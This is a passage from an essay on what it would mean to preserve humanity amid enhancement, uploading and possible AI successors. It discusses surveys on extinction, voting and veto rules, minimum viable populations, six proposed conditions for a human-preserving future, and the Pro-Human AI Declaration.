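Annas and his colleagues argue that a decision to alter the species should be democratic, so public opinion matters. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then used a thought experiment of Parfit's to find out how bad people think it is. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and those who did then said whether the step from no deaths to 80% dying was worse than the step from 80% to everyone. Choosing the second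 step implies a belief that extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because it also ends the future.

In samples of 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, each person read one of five versions. The table shows how many thought extinction was uniquely bad.

| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
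| It makes 80% or 100% of people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The last version changes the story as well as the wording. Survival now leads to a world without war or sadness, and it is reasonable to mind losing that future more. The reminder is a purer test of wording because it adds only that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, which was equally possible in the first version. Yet the share in Britain doubled. The reminder isn't neutral, because it draws attention to the future rather than to the dead. Among 71 people who consider reducing existential risk the most important cause, large majorities thought extinction uniquely bad in both versions they saw.

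The final version also told participants that, if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". This combines the end of the species with the end of what it made, which a defender of AI successors would want to separate.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed samples from the United States and China. In each sample, 66% to 70% said extinction within a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. Most imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone with great suffering. Respondents tended to think a painless extinction would be bad too, but that question was not about successors, who might carry on human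 progress.

The priority people gave to preventing extinction depended on how they were asked. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. When 251 others ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Answers about the likelihood of extinction depend just as much on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The median American in Coleman's first study put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. The samples differ and the 2023 statement set no date, but people probably also find it easier to agree with an alarming sentence than to write down a large number. In the 2023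 survey, 57% also agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

Public attitudes to brain implants depend heavily on their stated purpose. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about chips that would let people process information much faster. 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good, but 77% favoured implants that helped paralysed people to move. *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, which reports two experiments on brain devices, cautions that people may adjust their answers about enhancement to make a good impression. Asking the questions through short stories about imagined users reduces this problem.

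*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who believed in an afterlife, or felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of the universe, were more likely to condemn mind uploading. The study doesn't establish why. Some may think an upload leaves the soul behind, while others may feel less need to escape death.

These surveys don't cover whether people would accept conscious machines as humanity's successors. The closest is probably Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that people still prefer humans to make consequential decisions. Someone could want humans in charge of mortgages and hospitals without having any view about who should succeed humanity.

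### Do people differ on forecasts or on values?

Evidence could settle disputes about forecasts, so somebody has to decide between people only where they disagree about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the source of disagreement in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. It used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and compare optimists with pessimists. Two people checked 200 of the arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

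On existential risk, two thirds of the basic disagreements were about forecasts or causes, and only 11% were about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to keep it safe, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control and that there would be no second chance.

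Values seemed to matter more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a companion company, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements but doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is the same good as comfort from a human one. But the debate contained few arguments, so the larger role of values may be due to chance.

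The method probably understates how much people differ over replacement, because it pairs guests who are hopeful about the risks with guests who are fearful, and these pairs are likely to disagree about what will happen. Faggella, who wants a worthy AI successor, could make the same forecasts as someone who dreads one. Two guests who call extinction unacceptable might also mean different things by "extinction". Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. The method also covers only podcast guests, not the general public.

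### A vote, a veto or a free choice

Where people do disagree about values, a majority vote is one way to decide. Annas and his colleagues want a body that represents everyone on the planet, and name the United Nations as the only current candidate. But its General Assembly gives each country one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A world referendum would avoid that problem, but someone would have to write the question, and the text voters read with it could change their answers. In one study, a one-paragraph reminder doubled the share of British participants who thought extinction uniquely bad.

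Opponents of an irreversible change also have to win every vote, while supporters need to win only once. Suppose the world votes every ten years on replacing *Homo sapiens* with an edited species, and each vote has a 10% chance of passing. If the votes are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten in a century passes is about 65%. Requiring the change to pass three votes in a row would cut that chance to less than 1%. It would also protect later generations better than a single vote, because the first of them would get to vote too.

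Even a lasting majority might not have the right to decide everything. Habermas holds that in a constitutional democracy the majority must not impose its cultural way of life on minorities, beyond the political culture that everyone shares. Few people would let a majority order everybody to have a brain implant, even though most would accept that it can ban a dangerous drug.

A veto could protect people who want to stay as they are, and it could apply either to everyone's changes or only to changes to themselves. A veto over everyone's changes would block almost every change. Even if only one person in a million objected, there would be about 8,000 objectors, and any of them could deny a genetic edit to a family with a lethal inherited disease. A veto over changes to oneself is much easier to defend, and most countries already respect it when an adult refuses an operation.

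It is less clear whether people can use the weaker veto for their children. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, partly to preserve the community's way of life. Justice Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children. Habermas thinks a culture can last only by convincing its next generation, who can say no, and he rejects keeping cultures in "nature reserves". An unenhanced community would therefore have to let its grown children leave. But if an enhancement has to begin before birth, children whose parents refused it could never acquire it, even if they left.

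Free individual choice respects disagreement better than a vote does, and it allows people to learn from one another's mistakes. It works for an adult who wants a removable memory implant, but not for changes to an embryo, which somebody else chooses, or for a superintelligent AI, which a single company might build and everyone would have to live with.

It can also leave adults with no real option to stay unenhanced. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, each worth 100 to the person hired. Getting a memory implant means a loss of 5, counting both money and risk. Employers prefer applicants who have one and otherwise choose at random. The table shows the average result of each choice for an applicant.

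| | She gets the implant | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has it | 95 | 10 |
| Everybody else has it | 5 | 0 |

Each applicant is better off with the implant whatever the others do, so all 100 get one. Each then has the same one-in-ten chance of a job as before and is 5 worse off. Nobody forced them, and the law still allows them to refuse, but an applicant who refuses has no chance of a job.

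The example assumes that the implant affects only who gets the jobs. If it also made people better at the work, most of them might gain overall, but the person who refused it would still be unemployed. Similarly, no law requires Americans in outer suburbs to own a car, but once nearly everyone had one, the shops moved out to the highway and the buses stopped running.

To keep refusal a real option, a society would have to do more than permit it. It might forbid employers to ask about implants, keep schools that teach at an unenhanced pace, or pay people who fall behind. Each of these measures would take money from the enhanced or limit their freedom. Free choice would therefore depend on the other two rules, because refusal would need both a protected right and a majority willing to accept these burdens. In *Mixed world* the enhanced are that majority, and the longer they live with their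 enhancements, the harder they may find it to understand why anyone would refuse.

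## How could a human-preserving outcome be defined?

A society that pays to let people keep refusing these technologies, or signs a treaty against some change, needs to know what it is trying to preserve. A human-preserving outcome is a future in which whatever ought to last about humanity does last, but a lawmaker couldn't use that definition to check whether a particular future qualifies.

A useful definition has to rule out clear losses, such as *Dying out*, and allow ordinary changes, such as vaccination or the decline of Latin. People must be able to apply it while they can still affect the outcome. A token measure, such as keeping a few hundred humans in a reserve, should not satisfy it.

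Many definitions depend on whether a loss is permanent, which makes them hard to apply in time to act. Greaves points out that people just after an AI-backed dictatorship took over the world could not be certain that it would last, however likely that seemed. A usable definition therefore has to refer to things people can observe at the time, such as whether they still have any means of removing the dictator.

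### Six conditions

Disputes about humanity's survival keep coming back to the same six things. The table states each as a condition.

| Condition | Possible measure | How to meet it in letter only |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting population: enough living members of *Homo sapiens* to keep the species going without outside help | Number of adults who can have children, and births per woman | Keep 40,000 people in a walled park |
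| Descent: later beings come from us through an unbroken chain of parents and children | Family records and DNA | Let one edited family live on among billions of machines |
| Working capacities: most adults can reason, make things and cooperate without machines doing it for them | Unaided tests over decades, and the time people take to relearn a skill | Drill everyone for the tests and teach them nothing else |
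| Influence: what people want makes a difference to the largest common decisions | How often people get their way when they and the AI systems disagree | Hold monthly referendums on trivial matters |
| Free choice: nobody has to change, and nobody has to stay the same | Income, health and schooling of people who refuse a change | Permit refusal, but let employers turn away everyone who refuses |
| Way back: people can undo a change that turns out badly | Rehearsals, such as running a region without AI for a month | Install an off switch that would starve everyone who depends on the machines |

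The measure of influence uses cases where people and the AI disagree, because if they always want the same thing, the AI may be obeying people or may have taught them what to want. Rehearsals are useful for a similar reason. A hospital that has never cut its mains supply, for example, can't be sure its backup generator works.

### How many people are enough?

Most published estimates of the smallest population that could last come from people who plan space colonies, because a colony, like the survivors of a catastrophe, can't count on newcomers. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* cites the lowest estimate, 22 people, from a simulated Mars settlement that only had to maintain a population of at least ten for 28 years.

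*Computing the Minimal Crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulated a 6,300-year voyage to a planet orbiting the nearest star. For each year, the program simulated deaths, random pairings of men and women, and births. Relatives could not have children together, and new pregnancies stopped whenever the ship was 90% full. In year 2500, a disaster killed 30% of the crew. About half of the voyages failed when they started with 50 people, and none failed with 98. The anthropologist John Moore had earlier estimated that a crew would need 150 to 180 people.

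The rule about births mattered more than the size of the crew. When the program allowed an average of two children per woman regardless of conditions on board, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Salotti (2020) estimated the number of settlers needed on Mars from working hours, leaving out genetics. One person alone would have to produce air, food, metal and medicine, which would take more hours than one person has. People in a larger group can share a building or a furnace, so each has less to do. In Salotti's model, the work fits into the available hours once there are 110 people, a figure he calls a rough estimate.

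Geneticists give much higher numbers. They start from the effective population, roughly the number of people who pass on their genes, which is usually well below the total population. A common rule is that an effective population of 50 is needed to avoid inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* converts these into total human populations of 250 to 500 and 2,500 to 5,000. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, reports that some geneticists want to double both thresholds and that others think the old ones are high enough.

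Estimates for other animals are similar. Reed and colleagues, cited in *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, put the median for 102 vertebrate populations at 5,816 adults. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (Smith, 2014) recommends 40,000 people for a voyage of only five generations, to allow for inbreeding, the chance loss of genes and at least one severe catastrophe.

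These numbers differ so much because they are estimates of different things. Marin and Beluffi describe 98 as a lower limit, since their program leaves out mutation and the random loss of genes. None of the figures is an estimate of the population needed to keep universities, orchestras or computer-chip factories running. If the condition required only 40,000 people, it would still be met after a catastrophe that killed all but one person in every 200,000.

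Birth rates give earlier warning than population counts. Demographers usually say that a population replaces itself at 2.1 children per woman. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues calculate in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (2025) that a line of descent from one woman needs an average of about 2.7 to have any real chance of lasting, because some generation may eventually have no daughters or no sons. Only six of 100 simulated lines survived at 2.1.

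That result matters for a ship or a small island, but this kind of luck averages out among billions of people. If women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children indefinitely, each generation would be nearly 30% smaller than the last. The population would still take about 36 generations, or more than a thousand years, to fall from 8.3 billion to 40,000, so people would have plenty of time to notice the decline.

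### Genuine human life

The philosopher Hans Jonas was mainly concerned with how people live, which a count of people leaves out. In his 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that all earlier ethics took the human condition as fixed. It dealt with how people should treat those around them, and the effects of their actions usually came soon enough for them to see. But technology can remake human beings and harm people who will live centuries from now. Jonas therefore wanted us to act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

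Whether an outcome satisfies Jonas's principle can depend on the word "genuine". Jonas also gave a version without it, which forbids us to compromise "the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". *Dependent humans* arguably satisfies that version, since billions of people go on living on Earth, but Jonas would probably not have called their lives genuine.

Jonas's view of responsibility suggests what he meant by a genuine human life. As Philosophy World Democracy explains it, anyone who can bear responsibility has a duty to ensure that others who can bear it will exist in the future. On this reading, a genuine human life is one in which a person can answer for what she does. That excludes a world of people who can't reason or govern, but less clearly a world of conscious machines that can answer for their own actions. Jonas nevertheless concluded that there must be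 people.

de Oliveira (2025), in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being*, describes Jonas's fear that biotechnology would damage the "image" of the human being. People who set out to perfect humanity, on this account, have no such image to guide them. But people who want to preserve humanity need one just as much, because without it they can't tell when technology has done any damage. Jonas's advice for people in this position was restraint. Our power to act has outgrown our power to foresee and judge the results, and he thought our ignorance was itself a reason to hold back.

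### Keeping options open

Ord also wants humanity to hold back, but only for a period of reflection. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he imagines a period he calls the Long Reflection, when humanity has secured itself against existential catastrophe and can take its time to work out what it truly wants. Ord's strategy puts security before reflection, as the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. During the reflection, according to *Long reflection*, humanity would postpone ambitious projects that it might be unable to undo. Hanson (2021), a critic of the idea, quotes proposed lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to "thousands or millions of years".

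A human-preserving outcome could be defined as one in which humanity can still choose among a wide range of futures. The advantage is that people who disagree about what a human being should be can still agree to leave that question open for now.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could become secure without first making the kind of choice it is supposed to postpone. To end the risk of nuclear war, for instance, people might have to set up a world government, which they might later find impossible to get rid of.

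The definition also has to specify which options matter, since almost any decision closes some. Ines would want to keep the option of remaining *Homo sapiens*, while Tom might care more about being able to improve on it. Individuals can also lose an option that stays open for humanity. About 60 million people die every year, so if caution delayed an effective treatment for ageing by a century, billions of people who might have taken it would die first.

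### The definitions and the six cases

The table shows whether humanity lasts under each definition. "Species only" uses the interbreeding concept of a species. "Bodies with abilities" is Finneron-Burns's definition, which requires human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Under "human agency", humanity lasts as long as we or our biological descendants have real influence over the common future. The uploads are conscious, and where a case doesn't specify how well its inhabitants live, they live well and can think for themselves.

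| Case | Species only | Bodies with abilities | Abilities in any body | Human agency | Jonas | Open options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dying out | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Edited descendants | No | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Uploads | No | No | Yes | Depends | No | Depends |
| AI successors | No | No | Yes | No | No | Depends |
| Dependent humans | Yes | No | No | No | No | Depends |
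| Mixed world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes |

*Edited descendants* divides the definitions most evenly. Finneron-Burns's answer depends on whether "human bodies" includes the altered bodies of our descendants, and Jonas's on whether their lives are genuine. Under open options, the answer depends on whether the descendants could reverse the edits, which would be much easier if someone had stored the old DNA.

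Anyone who cares only about abilities can accept both *Uploads* and *AI successors*. The agency definition treats them differently because, on the psychological view, the people who steer after everyone has uploaded are the same people who steered before, while AI successors were never human, however wisely they govern. Jonas's answer is "No" in both cases because he asks for human *life*. In his other work, he treated metabolism, a creature's constant exchange of matter with its surroundings, as the mark of a living thing.

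The clearest failure in the table is the "Yes" for *Dependent humans* under species only, since hardly anyone who wants humanity to last would be content with people who can't reason without a machine. People disagree more about whether the "Yes" for *AI successors* under abilities in any body is a failure. It looks like one to Finneron-Burns, but Shiller would call it the right answer.

The open-options column is mostly "Depends" because the cases describe only people's present situation, and that definition also requires knowing what they could do next. The definition can still be applied in practice, because those missing facts could be investigated. In *Dependent humans*, for example, an inspector could find out whether anyone still knew how to teach the others.

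### All six conditions or any one of them

Each of the six conditions could be met in only a token way if it were the sole requirement. Requiring all six might prevent this, but the spread of farming would have failed that test, and few people think it ended humanity. Many foragers had no real choice about farming, since farmers took over their land. Most of their descendants can no longer live off wild plants and animals, and they could not all go back to foraging, because it would feed only a small fraction of today's population.

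A definition that required people to choose every change and be able to reverse it would rule out a heritable edit that removed a fatal disease, because the child can't choose it. Most people would welcome that edit, and many would also welcome changes they could never undo. The definition would therefore count some welcome decisions by parents and doctors as threats to humanity.

Accepting any one condition by itself would be worse. If free choice were enough, an outcome would count as human-preserving even if the last generation freely decided to have no children and leave everything to machines. If a way back were enough, it would count even if no humans were alive, as long as machines kept frozen embryos and the equipment to raise them.

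A definition has to make some conditions compulsory so that plenty of one thing can't make up for the total absence of another, but it can set them low enough to leave room for change. Requiring any four of the six conditions is a natural compromise, but it could let *Uploads* pass even though no biological humans remained, because the uploads might have working capacities, influence, free choice and a vault of embryos.

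### A floor with freedom above it

One definition would set a minimum and let people do as they liked once it was met. The minimum might be ten million unenhanced people living in several parts of the world. They would have to be able to run farms, schools and courts without AI, and they would have an agreed share in decisions that affect everyone. Anyone else could edit their children's genes, enlarge their own memory or upload their mind to a computer.

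This allows the cure for the fatal disease and rules out *Dying out*, *AI successors* and *Dependent humans*. It also rules out *Uploads* and *Edited descendants*, because nobody in those cases remains unenhanced. Tom would object that the family line in *Edited descendants* is intact and that nothing needed protecting.

The floor could also conflict with free choice. Suppose that eight billion people start out unenhanced and have just enough children to replace themselves, but half of each generation chooses enhancement. After ten generations, or about 300 years, fewer than eight million unenhanced people are left. If only one in ten chooses it, the number takes about 1,900 years to fall below ten million. Either way, the law would then have to make the next person who wants enhancement stay unenhanced, for the sake of a species she would rather leave. *‘Humanity’* notes that the good of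 humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict, and this would be a sharp case.

A minimum population of unenhanced humans might be maintained without forcing anyone to stay, if some communities wanted to remain unenhanced and had enough children. If 15% of each generation leaves, a community needs about 2.5 children per woman, instead of 2.1, to keep its numbers steady. The Amish lose roughly that share, but their families are so large that their population has been doubling about every twenty years. If the unenhanced population were maintained this way, most *Homo sapiens* in the year 3000 might be Amish.

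People may also be tempted to treat a floor as a target. In his review of *On the brink between extinction and persistence*, the environmental scientist Mark Schwartz warned that minimum populations encourage managers to let a species fall to the lowest permitted number, and he compared this to the problems of managing fisheries. A government required to preserve ten million unenhanced people might see no reason to help the eleventh million. It would be safer to set the floor well above the number anyone thinks necessary, and to require action before the population falls to it.

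### Unenhanced people beside far more capable ones

If most people used their freedom above the floor to become posthuman, the result would be the *Mixed world* case. It meets nearly every definition in the table, which makes it an attractive compromise, but it preserves humanity only as long as the unenhanced minority is safe.

The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, already live beside a vastly more powerful society. They have bows and spears and usually drive visitors away, but they could not hold off the Indian navy. They survive because India leaves them alone and forbids anyone to approach the island. In Tasmania, British colonists arrived in 1803 and wanted the land for sheep. Within about thirty years, violence and disease had killed all but a few hundred of the several thousand Aboriginal people there. The gap in power was huge in both places, but India had far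 less use for North Sentinel Island than the colonists had for Tasmania.

An enhanced majority might be very rich, which would make it easier to afford protecting the unenhanced minority. If protection cost 1% of the world's income and that income then grew a hundredfold, the same protection would cost 0.01%. But the supply of land and sunlight doesn't grow with income, and the majority might come to want the minority's share badly, especially if it ran enormous computers.

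Protection also has to last. If there is a 1% chance in each century that it ends for good, the minority has about a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years. To raise that to 90%, that risk would have to fall to about 0.1% per century. No human government has lasted long enough for anyone to know whether this is achievable.

The unenhanced minority would be safer if it didn't rely entirely on goodwill. If people enhanced themselves to many different degrees, as Bostrom expects, there would be no single line between the strong and the weak, and the slightly enhanced might side with the unenhanced for fear of being next. The minority could also hold a veto over changes to the laws that protect it, though the veto would work only if the majority obeyed it. Or a society could permit only enhancements that left people's concern for the unenhanced intact. That might protect the minority better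 than any law, but parents and governments would then be designing the values of enhanced children, which is close to what Habermas feared.

I think an unenhanced minority could reasonably hope to be secure for centuries, though without any guarantee. Like the subjects of a kind AI government, it would also depend on those in power to let it live as it does. So *Mixed world* can preserve the species, its bodies and its abilities, but it preserves human influence only if the enhanced majority is part of humanity. People who don't count the majority as human will see the minority as living on a large, comfortable reserve.

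### What recent commitments include

Many people who say that the future should stay human leave out most of these conditions. In a May 2026 tweet about augmenting people and not replacing them, Altman rejects *AI successors*, at least as an aim, but doesn't mention influence, refusal or a way back. Merge Labs wants to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience". That covers capacities, and "agency" could include influence or free choice, but the phrase is too short to tell. Altman and Merge Labs may believe more than they say in these short public statements, but nobody could hold either of them to a condition they haven't stated.

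Researchers who define disasters also imply what they want to preserve. A future that avoided all three outcomes Sienicki and Sienicki define would have living humans, a civilization they could sustain or rebuild, and influence they could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a species that can no longer reproduce isn't extinct while some of its members are alive, so without the condition on civilization, a future with only a last generation unable to have children would still count as preserving humanity. Their definitions don't require that individuals be free to accept or refuse a change. Finneron-Burns's definition has no separate condition for influence, free choice or recovery.

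The most detailed commitment is in a campaign document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which dates from a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans. More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it, according to its website. The signatories include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft.

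It is strongest on influence. It states that "humanity must remain in control" and calls for people to have the capacity as well as the authority to understand and override AI systems. This is better than giving people only a right to decide, which they could keep long after they stopped understanding the decisions. It covers working capacities by calling for AI that will "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users and by protecting children's development. For a way back, it requires off switches and forbids AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". The rule against irreversible limits is important because an off switch alone does not help people who would starve if they used it.

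The principles only partly protect free choice. Under them, people should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, and AI must not curtail their liberty, but no principle protects someone who refuses a brain implant.

The declaration doesn't address population or descent. Its preamble objects that an influential fringe favors "altering or replacing humanity itself", yet none of its principles mentions enhancement or defines humanity. *Dying out* would break none of them if everyone decided to have no children and kept AI under perfect control to the end. The declaration forbids companies to design AI that deserves legal personhood, which would presumably rule out the conscious machines of *AI successors*. Whether it would also rule out uploads depends on whether an upload is an AI system or a person who has moved to a computer.

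A declaration about AI doesn't have to cover gene editing or birth rates. But this one requires *humanity* to stay in control, and in *Mixed world* people could disagree about whether it had. Humanity is firmly in charge if the enhanced majority are human, but otherwise it lost control long ago.

The campaign also published a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, in which 80% chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Those answers combine two questions, so someone who wanted strict rules but didn't mind machines making the decisions had no good option. The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supports them in the same way and adds that work is essential to human dignity. The vagueness probably helped keep the coalition together.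 Its members, who include both Bannon and Rice, can agree that people should be able to switch off a machine, but some might have left over a clause on whether the descendants of edited children are still human.
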